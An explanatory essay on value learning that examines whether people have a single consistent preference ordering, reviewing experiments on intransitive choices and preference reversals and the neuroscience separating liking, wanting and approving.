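# Human preference types and the rules for combining them in value learning

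## What does value learning assume about a person's preferences?

Value learning is a way to give an AI system goals that match what people value. Programmers build a system that infers what people value from their behaviour, statements or reactions and acts on those inferences, rather than writing the goals themselves. According to *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Daniel Dewey suggested the idea in 2011 in "Learning What to Value". The entry describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood.

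Value learning is appealing because a machine might be able to learn goals from people who cannot state them. In chess, the goal is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write a comparable formula for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat the egg and table examples in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour.

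A value learner needs some initial assumptions about what it is trying to learn. Most of the field borrows these from economics and decision theory, assuming that each person has preferences, that the preferences form one consistent ranking, and that numbers can represent the ranking.

### Preference orderings and utility functions

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether a person regards one as at least as good as the other. Someone strictly prefers B to A if she regards B as at least as good as A but not A as at least as good as B, and she is indifferent between them if she regards each as at least as good as the other. The standard treatment, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, adds two conditions. Completeness means that she can compare any two options in the set. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least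 as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A relation that meets both conditions is a preference ordering, which ranks all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties.

Completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good, is stronger than it looks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person might prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. Whether this counts as a failure of completeness depends on what "preference" means. Many economists have treated a preference as whatever a person would choose, which makes her preferences complete automatically, since she has to choose something. If a preference is a considered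 judgement, she may not have one. A system that learns only from choices therefore treats every choice as a considered judgement, even when the person chose without reaching one.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. Three options are enough to show why a loop rules it out. Suppose a shopper is comparing cars, and a different feature strikes her each time (the philosopher Larry Temkin has used cases of this kind against transitivity). She prefers B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is more beautiful. A utility function *u* would have to satisfy

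u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C).

Together, these give u(A) > u(C) > u(B) > u(A), so u(A) would have to be larger than itself. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so no choice of numbers can avoid this contradiction.

The usual defence of transitivity is that such a shopper loses money. If she owns A, she should be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A. She ends with the car she started with and less cash, and a dealer could repeat the trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that this argument works only if, whatever she has already paid, the next swap is always worth some further sum to her. John Broome defends transitivity differently. If the comparison changes how she sees the car, he argues, the description of the option should include that change, and if it doesn't, her ranking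 should not shift. This saves the axiom but makes it harder to learn from her choices, because "A when compared with C" becomes a separate option from "A when compared with B", and what she did in one comparison becomes a weaker guide to the other.

A utility function can be ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal function represents only the order of someone's preferences. If someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking as well as 100, 1 and 0 do. A cardinal function also shows how far apart the options are, which takes more information to find. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it standard to offer the person a lottery between the best and worst options, and to vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and the middle option. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok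 and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Cardiff gets a utility of 1, Bangkok 3/4 and Amsterdam 0.

Even these numbers have an arbitrary zero and unit, so 5, 4 and 1 would do just as well. Two people can therefore have the same cardinal utilities even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Adding their utilities is meaningless without a further assumption about how the two scales relate. The same problem arises within one person if one set of numbers measures how much she enjoys things and another measures how strongly she approves of them.

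Learning systems mostly use reward functions, which are closely related to utility functions. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and the action taken in it, and the system tries to maximize the total over time, often counting later rewards for less. Unlike a utility function, which can rank whole histories in any order, a reward function has to build a history's value from its separate moments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the wish to keep a promise as an example of what this form handles badly, because the value of an act today depends on what the person said last week. The reward function can capture that wish only if the description of today's state includes the promise. Because the system adds rewards up, it also treats them as cardinal quantities, so a ranking alone is not enough.

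### Learning from behaviour and from judgements

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much of a known reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Researchers first specify the possible states, the available actions, and the chance that each action leads from one state to another. They then propose a reward function, compute how someone maximising it would act, compare this with what people did, and adjust the reward until the two match as closely as possible. Because nobody acts perfectly, most versions allow for noise. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its expected utility).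 The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Human judgements are the other main source, and they matter most for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator sees a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the predicted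 probability as 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 0.69 predicts that two people in three will pick the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes in a research brief that some of the judgements now come from other language models.

Both methods assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Neither tests this assumption, and behaviour alone could not show whether it holds, because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, you can assign an arbitrary score to every state and add the expected change in that score, suitably discounted, to each reward. This leaves the best course of action unchanged, so behaviour in that setting cannot distinguish the original reward from the altered one.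 In a different setting, however, the best action under each can differ. *Future Directions for Ambitious Value Learning* (Shah, 2018) describes a more extreme case, in which a learner without further assumptions cannot distinguish a person who pursues her goals perfectly from one who pursues the opposite goals perfectly badly, so it needs a theory of human error that the data cannot supply.

Most models assume that a person has a single ranking of outcomes and treat choices that depart from it as noise. If a dieter eats a slice of cake, a model with one reward function and some noise can explain the choice in only two ways: the dieter values the cake more than the diet, or the dieter slipped. It cannot represent a dieter who enjoyed the cake, felt drawn to it and disapproved of eating it, all at once and without being mistaken about any of the three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues remark that the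 word "preference" hides this problem because it can refer to a disposition to choose, a subjective liking or an all-things-considered judgement. Kanwal and Tran (2026) similarly argue in *Constructive Alignment* that much AI research "quietly assumes" that preferences are stable and that choice merely reveals them, while people in fact hold several layers of preference, from momentary urges to abstract values, which can conflict.

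### Conflict within a person and disagreement between people

Preferences can conflict within one person, as with the dieter, or between people, as when two annotators disagree about which answer is better. This section is mainly about conflict within one person. Researchers have done far more experiments on disagreement between people, largely because developers pool many annotators' judgements and have to handle differences between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, for instance, is about the common practice of fitting a single reward function to users whose preferences vary.

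The experiments bear on the dieter because both problems have the same mathematical structure, in which several rankings of the same options must be combined into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same notation for an architect weighing cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety as for a group of friends planning a holiday. Both problems can produce cycles. Suppose three people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. Dong and colleagues work through a case with the same two-thirds proportions. To match them, the score gap from each answer to the next would have to be log 2, which adds up to 3 log 2 around the circle. But the gaps between fixed scores always add up to zero around a circle, so no single reward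 function can fit all three comparisons.

The arithmetic is the same if the three rankings belong to one person and describe what she enjoys, what she feels drawn to and what she approves of. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved a general result of this kind in 1986. They showed that no rule for deriving a person's overall preferences from her partial ones can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive ranking, even when each partial ranking is complete and transitive.

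Theorems about voters also apply to the parts of one person, but an argument that a particular voting rule is fair to voters has to be made again for those parts. Majority voting seems reasonable among people because each of them has a claim to count equally. It is far from clear that a craving has a claim to count equally with a considered judgement. According to the encyclopedia, majority rules are common for combining the wishes of different people but not for combining the aspects of a decision.

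### The 2018 proposal

Nandi (2018) applied this way of thinking to AI in *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, posted on 13 November 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on aligning AI with human aims. The post is motivated by everyday conflicts, such as a dieter who avoids fatty food but still enjoys it, an addict who keeps taking a drug he no longer enjoys, and a friend who says he doesn't want help but does. Nandi reads these as competition between different types of preference: liking (pleasure), wanting (the pull towards action) and approving (considered endorsement). He argues that a system with only one source of evidence will often get an incomplete picture. People who state their preferences may lie, leave things out or not know what they are. Inverse reinforcement learning, applied to a dieter with little willpower, may conclude that the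 dieter wanted to eat as much sugar as possible. The aim is to measure the types separately and then combine them, for example in a household robot whose employer is on a diet and loves sweets. The types could be combined using a descriptive model of how people do combine their preferences, or a normative model of how an AI system should combine them.

Researchers can test a descriptive model by comparing its predictions with what people do. A good one would predict that the dieter will often eat the cake, but this does not mean the robot should serve it. A normative model might have the robot keep the cake out of sight. The dieter's choices alone cannot show that this is right, because the dispute is partly about whether the robot should act on those choices. Someone has to say which of the dieter's preferences should prevail, or who gets to decide.

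## Does a person have a single preference ordering?

There are three reasons to doubt that people have a single consistent ranking of their preferences. They sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, their answers depend on how a question is framed, and some pairs of options seem impossible to rank. If the dieter did have one consistent ranking and his behaviour merely reflected it badly, nobody would have to decide which of his preferences should prevail.

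### Choices that run in circles

In the early 1950s the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences* describes partner x as very intelligent, plain and well off; y as intelligent, very good looking and poor; and z as fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. May showed the students two partners at a time and did not let them answer that they were indifferent. Seventeen of them preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x.

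A student can end up in this circle by following a rule that sounds sensible, which is to pick whichever partner is better on more of the three attributes:

| Comparison | More intelligent | Better looking | Richer | Better on two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x | y | x | x |
| y or z | y | y | z | y |
| z or x | x | z | z | z |

Each attribute taken alone gives a consistent ranking: x, y, z for intelligence, y, z, x for looks, and z, x, y for wealth. The circle comes from the counting, just as it did for the three people ranking answers. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it for elections in 1785. (Kenneth Arrow later extended the problem to every reasonable voting rule that compares candidates two at a time.)

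May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory "cannot reflect, even to an approximation, the existing preferences of individuals". His data don't support so broad a conclusion. Some students made intransitive choices between potential partners, but the other 45 chose transitively, as they would if they cared mostly about one attribute or added up each partner's merits.

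We also don't know that the 17 were counting attributes. A different attribute may have come to mind at random in each comparison. Two of the three attributes favour x over y, so the student would pick x with probability 2/3, and the same goes for y over z and z over x. The chance of the full circle would be (2/3)³ = 8/27, which predicts about 18 students out of 62. The opposite circle would have probability 1/27, which predicts about two students. May found 17 students with the first circle and none with the opposite one. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, prove that 8/27 is the highest rate at which anyone drawing at random from consistent rankings can produce one particular circle, so May's result is just below that maximum. It could have come from 17 students who counted attributes or from 62 students who each had three rankings and switched between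 them. May could not tell which, because he put each comparison to each student only once.

Asking people the same questions twice helps show which inconsistencies in their judgments persist. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the exercise two months later. Only three students avoided circular judgments, such as rating A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. But more than 90 percent of the circles in the first session did not recur in the second, and Rose attributed those to carelessness. The few that recurred involved crimes that the students had rated as nearly equal.

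### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) tried to produce circular preferences that would recur. The first of his five gambles offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. The average return rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Tversky showed the odds as the black part of a disc, without numbers, which made neighbouring gambles look much the same. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbours and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the odds when they compared the first gamble with the last. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the next one, but would prefer the last to the first.

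Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and gave them every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75 percent of the time, the second over the third 85 percent, the third over the fourth 80 percent and the fourth over the fifth 85 percent, but chose the first over the fifth only 15 percent of the time. For six of the eight students, the majority choices formed a circle. The students told him they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. In a second experiment, on college admissions, a participant who saw his own circles said "I must have made a mistake somewhere". When Tversky explained the rule that would produce them, the participant called it a reasonable way to choose.

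Tversky also worked out when such comparisons are safe. Suppose a person compares x and y one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. She prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0,

where uᵢ scores an option on attribute i and φᵢ says how much a difference of a given size counts. If every φᵢ just multiplies by a constant, the sum is a total score for x minus a total score for y, and circles are impossible. With three or more attributes, Tversky proved, this is the only case in which they are impossible. May's majority rule is at the other extreme, since a difference counts for the same however large it is.

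### Were the circles only noise?

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that researchers had mistaken changeable choices for circular preferences. In its example, a student lets his adviser choose where to meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 cases out of 30. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking changes from day to day but is transitive on each one. The student created the circle by pooling the days, and Tversky could have done the same by pooling a participant's repeated choices.

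Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, then however often the ranking changes,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

No ranking can contribute more than 1 to the total, because any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. The adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and just passes. Someone who picks x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent and x over z only 70 percent scores 1.1 and fails, even though her majority choices rank x first, y second and z third.

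On this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants departed significantly from consistent rankings. Four of 107 sets of data pooled across participants also did, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 students, without screening them first and with three sets of gambles, 2 of the 54 sets of choices failed the test, both from the same student.

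This is a good defence of transitivity, but it gives up the single ranking. A learner that fitted one score to each meeting place would infer that the adviser didn't care where she met her student. A learner that also recorded the day could find a simple, stable rule. Broome's advice to describe options in more detail works well here because anyone can look up where the adviser teaches. It works less well for May's students, because the missing detail may be which attribute happened to come to mind.

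The test also misses some circular preferences. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) imagines a person who follows one circle a third of the time, the opposite circle a third of the time and a consistent ranking otherwise. She passes the test even though her preferences are circular two-thirds of the time. Birnbaum instead asks each question twice within a short session and treats a changed answer as a slip, while allowing real preferences to change between sessions. Over 30 sessions, 7 of 22 people showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed.

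Birnbaum took his design from Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), which used lotteries built to produce circles. In one set, the first lottery paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3, the second paid £10 for certain, and the third paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. About 60 percent of 100 students chose in a circle, while random switching between consistent rankings can explain a rate of at most a third. However, only 34 percent chose in a circle both times they answered, and in the other ten sets the rate was between 4 and 35 percent.

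The speed of a choice can also help separate circles from slips. People take longer over near-ties, which is also where they make most of their mistakes, so a circle that came from mistakes should usually include a slow choice. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) found that in two earlier lottery experiments, 54 percent and 90 percent of the circles consisted entirely of fast choices. They also applied a stricter test, counting a person as preferring x to y only if, for every time limit, she chose x within the limit at least as often as she chose y. Someone who switches between consistent rankings, as the adviser does, should fail this test on at least one pair in the circle, but a substantial proportion of the circles passed.

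The test depends on people choosing faster when their preferences are stronger, and there is a lot of evidence that they do. I would not generalize the results much beyond the laboratory, since nearly all of them come from small gambles that researchers designed to induce mistakes.

### Answers that depend on the question

A second kind of inconsistency needs only two options. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average return, one very likely to win a modest sum and the other a long shot at a larger one. In one pair, quoted by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet had a 97 percent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, and the long shot had a 31 percent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Their average returns are $3.85 and about $3.93.

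Across three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 261 male undergraduates choose between paired bets and later price each bet separately. Many who chose the safer bet later priced the long shot higher. One student chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times. He bid 400 points for the first bet each time, but 500, 650 and 550 for the bet he had turned down. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

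The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that such reversals would disappear once people had money at stake. They tested this in 1979 by paying one group a flat fee and letting another play for real money. When people in the flat-fee group chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the group playing for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

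If the student's prices showed what the bets were worth to him, his preferences would be circular. The long shot would be worth at least 500 points to him and the safer bet 400, so he should prefer the long shot, which he turned down three times. A simpler explanation is that the prices are wrong. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. If they don't adjust enough, they overprice the bet with the big prize. The student's bids fit this explanation, because both bets return about 385 points on average, and he bid close to that for the safer one and far more for the long shot.

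That explains why the two methods disagree, but it doesn't prove that choosing is the accurate one. People who choose between bets may give too much weight to the odds. A system that learned from this student's choices and a system that learned from his prices would rank the bets in opposite orders, and neither set of data contains anything to show which system had it right. (What people say they prefer and what they choose can come apart too, even when nobody asks for a price.)

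### Options that resist ranking

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both defended the small-improvement argument, which is meant to show that someone can prefer neither a poor democracy nor a rich autocracy without being indifferent between them.

A student may think that a career in law would be neither better nor worse for her than a career in philosophy. Raising the lawyer's salary by $500 a year would make the legal career better than it was. If the two careers had been equally good, the better-paid legal career would therefore be better than philosophy. Yet the student may well think it isn't, in which case the original careers were not equally good. Raz concludes that such options cannot be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". A utility function cannot represent either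 view, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Birnbaum mentions a similar case that a reward model would get wrong. Someone chooses a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time. She always chooses Rome plus $1 over Rome, but chooses Rome plus $1 over Paris only half the time. The model would have to give Rome and Paris the same score because of the even split. If Rome plus $1 beats Rome 99 percent of the time, its score must be about 4.6 higher, so the model would predict that it beats Paris 99 percent of the time too.

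Birnbaum describes this traveller as indifferent, and she may be. Perhaps she notices the dollar only when the trips are otherwise identical, much as Tversky's students ignored small differences in odds. The small-improvement argument works only if she notices and cares about the improvement, and it still doesn't decide her choice between the trips.

Some philosophers accept the student's reaction but deny that it reveals a gap. John Broome argues that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that in some cases it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. A small raise would leave the comparison borderline, just as losing one hair rarely settles whether a man is bald. Others attribute the reaction to ignorance. On their view, one career is better or the two are equal, but the student doesn't know which, and $500 is too little to remove her doubt. Chang answers the appeal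 to ignorance with cases in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. Someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea may think that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Vagueness is harder to dismiss, since a person's own tastes can be vague.

Neither reply gives the student a complete set of considered preferences, which matters for value learning, even if the careers do have a proper ranking, or at least no definite gap separates them. If she doesn't know which career is better, she has not yet formed a preference between them. If her standards are vague, she could make them precise in several ways, each with its own ranking, and she definitely prefers one career only if it ranks higher in all of them.

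The experiments on circles can't show how common such gaps are, because May and Tversky both made people choose. Regenwetter and colleagues object that forcing a choice can also create circles, because someone with no preference may choose each option about half the time, and small samples of near-even choices easily form a circle by chance.

### No ranking, several rankings or a bad measurement

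These findings need different fixes. Preference cycles that recur and survive the tests for error, and pairs of options that a person still can't rank after thinking the matter over, are the best evidence that she has no ordering of those options. More data of the same kind won't help a learner in these cases, because it will keep fitting one score per option when no such scores describe her preferences.

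The adviser has several orderings, or one that depends on where she is, and a learner can serve her well once it knows what makes her switch. May's students may be like her. Rose's careless judges give no reason to abandon a single ranking, and a learner can average out their slips by asking more often. Preference reversals are probably mostly measurement errors too, but asking more often does not remove them, since one student made the same reversal three times. Someone has to find out which method of asking distorts the answer, or whether both do.

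Even good evidence that a person has several rankings does not show that they have several types of preference. May's three rankings were based on the partners' intelligence, looks and wealth, and a student could hold a single attitude, such as approval, towards all three features. To show that liking, wanting and approving produce different rankings, researchers have to measure a person's pleasure, motivation and judgement separately for the same options.

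## What are liking, wanting and approving, and do they come apart?

Nandi defines liking as experienced pleasure. Wanting is whatever triggers a person to act and makes her seek something out. Nandi takes this sense of wanting from neuroscience and uses "desire" for what people ordinarily call wanting. A smoker can therefore want a cigarette in Nandi's sense while wishing she weren't about to light one. Approving involves reasoning. A person approves of what she thinks she should do, especially if it serves her goals or fits her image of herself.

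### Eight combinations

A person can be for or against something in each of these ways, which makes eight combinations. Nandi gives an example of each:

| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Experiencing love |
| + | + | − | Eating chocolate |
| + | − | + | Many hobbies, which people enjoy and approve of but rarely get round to |
| + | − | − | Eating foie gras |
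| − | + | + | Running, just before the runner's high |
| − | + | − | Taking a drug that the addict no longer enjoys |
| − | − | + | Working |
| − | − | − | Torture |

The entry for working is hard to reconcile with the definition of wanting. Nandi writes that wanting "always has to precede acting", but many people who feel no pull towards their jobs still go to work. Either they want to in Nandi's sense, perhaps because of the pay, or people can act without wanting to. A minus in the wanting column probably has to mean a weak pull rather than none.

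Nandi concludes from the examples that the three types are independent. The examples do show that no two of the attitudes settle the third. If you know that someone likes and wants chocolate, she may or may not approve of eating it. But two attitudes are statistically independent only if knowing one tells you nothing about how likely the other is, and eight examples can't show that. Suppose someone rates 100 activities. She gives three pluses to 44 of them and three minuses to another 44, and puts two in each of the other six rows. Every row has something in it, yet she wants 46 of the 50 activities she likes and only 4 of the 50 she dislikes, so her liking is an excellent guide to her wanting. (Nandi accepts that the types affect one another, and suggests that people may get more pleasure from doing things they approve of.)

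The examples don't show that there are exactly three types either. Approval, as Nandi defines it, covers two things that can conflict. An employee may think that asking for a pay rise would serve her goals but also feel that it is beneath her. If these counted as separate types, the table would need sixteen rows, and with some thought one could probably find an example for each.

Changing one type and finding that the other stays the same would be better evidence that the two are distinct. Neuroscientists have done this with liking and wanting.

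### Rats that enjoyed sugar but wouldn't seek it

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they believed this too until experiments on rats changed their minds.

Rats can't report pleasure, so the researchers watched their faces. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips, as human babies, apes and monkeys also do, and bitter tastes make rats gape. The researchers used these reactions to measure liking, and they measured wanting by whether the rat would go after food and eat it.

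The researchers then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two of the brain's reward areas, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. The rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward on their own. But they still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when the researchers ran a sweet solution into their mouths. These signs were not just a fixed reflex, because the rats gaped at the taste after being trained to dislike it, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions to another sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue and eat more food, but they didn't appear to enjoy it any more than before.

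A later experiment made rats want something they had no reason to like. A rat that touches an electrified rod normally avoids it after one or two shocks. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region that feeds into the same motivational circuits, each time a rat met the rod. The rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. According to Robinson and Berridge, the shocks remained unpleasant and the stimulation did not increase liking. When researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, the rats pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, the rats did the reverse.

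Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation between wanting and liking "apparent". On Rolls's theory, genes specify certain things as rewards, and the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and produces the emotion when the reward arrives. This makes sense because a pleasure that an animal never sought would do little for its survival, and it is a good reason to expect liking and wanting to occur together most of the time. But a toxin or an experimenter can still separate two processes with a common origin by interfering with one of them, and drugs of abuse may do the same outside the laboratory.

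### Endorphins and dopamine

Nandi's post says that liking happens through endorphins, which are among the body's own opioids, and that dopamine regulates wanting. The claim about dopamine is roughly right. Robinson and Berridge still think dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting, although they call it only one link in a chain that also involves glutamate, opioids and several other chemicals.

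The first half is more misleading. Murata and Berridge (2026, *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*) injected tiny doses of three drugs into a small region at the base of rats' brains and counted the rats' reactions to weak sugar water. One drug acted on opioid receptors, one was orexin, and the third mimicked GABA, which usually quietens brain cells. In the inner part of the region, all three increased the signs of liking. At most a few millimetres to the side, none of them did, and the opioid drug slightly reduced liking. The injections produced no licking until the sugar arrived, so the drugs seem to have made the taste more pleasant rather than simply triggering licking.

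So opioids can raise or lower liking depending on where they act, and other chemicals can raise it too. Opioids can also affect wanting. Injecting them into the dorsal striatum makes rats respond more strongly to cues for a reward. Murata and Berridge place the hotspots for liking inside the larger circuits that generate wanting. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review from outside this line of experiments, likewise describes the circuits for the two as "overlapping but distinct". We therefore couldn't work out how much a person likes or wants something from the level of a single chemical in her brain.

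### What addiction adds

Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, but people can say how much they enjoy things. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who have become apathetic towards chocolate or vanilla milkshakes still rate the taste as highly as other people do. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 percent of patients on them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients start taking far more of their medication than prescribed, and they want it more than other patients do without liking it more.

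Robinson and Berridge think something similar happens in drug addiction. In susceptible people, repeated use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This increases wanting but not liking, and the effect can last for years after the person stops using the drug. Not everyone is susceptible, and only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

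An addict who no longer enjoys his drug is therefore unusual. Robinson and Berridge see little evidence that addicts usually lose their enjoyment. They accept some of the blame for the impression that their theory requires this, because a figure in their original 1993 paper showed liking falling as wanting rose. In Nandi's table, most of the drinkers in the ten-year study would have a plus for both liking and wanting at the start and at the end. The table would not show the change in how much they wanted alcohol compared with how much they liked it. A value learner would need to know the strength of each attitude as well as its sign.

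*Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls the theory "useful, but incomplete" because it concentrates on rising motivation and neglects the processes that normally limit motivation, such as the response to frustration. Other critics give more weight to withdrawal or habit. These disputes are mainly about what drives addiction, so someone could think that withdrawal explains most relapses and still accept that wanting and liking are separate.

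Wanting need not be conscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one of two buttons for an injection. On a day when one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel, they said both were worthless and insisted they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A system that learned only from their choices would infer that they preferred the cocaine, though it is hard to say they did in any sense that a helpful machine should take into account.

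Wanting also depends heavily on cues. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but start to as the plane nears its destination. Presumably they would enjoy one just as much mid-flight. They would look inconsistent to a learner that ignored the setting, as would the adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on where she was teaching. Similarly, the household robot might help the dieter by keeping the cake out of sight, because he would want it less while still liking cake as much as ever.

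Sometimes people act without wanting at all, or at least without wanting what their action gets them. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor replied that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, mentions a test in which young children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats even though they understand that this will get them only two. If wanting has to precede every action, as Nandi writes, then Guthrie wanted to smoke and the children wanted to point, but we learn little from that about what would be good to give them.

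### Approval and second-order desires

There is no comparable body of brain evidence for approval. Robinson and Berridge discuss damage to the frontal cortex that weakens self-control, but self-control is different from approval, since an addict who can't resist a drug may disapprove of taking it as strongly as anyone.

The idea comes from philosophy. Nandi doesn't cite Harry Frankfurt, but the conflict between the dieter's craving and his judgement resembles one Frankfurt described in 1971 in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate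 on her work.

Frankfurt imagined three addicts who take the same drug but differ in how they see their desires. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him, a phrase quoted in notes from Pomona College. The wanton addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad to have the desire that moves him. A learner that observed only their behaviour could not tell the three apart. But the unwilling addict might be grateful for a machine that hid the drug, while the willing addict would probably be angry with it.

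Approval in Nandi's sense is broader than Frankfurt's volitions, which are about desires. It covers any state or action that a person thinks fits her goals or self-image. The dieter might disapprove of eating the cake but not mind craving it, perhaps because he knows he can resist.

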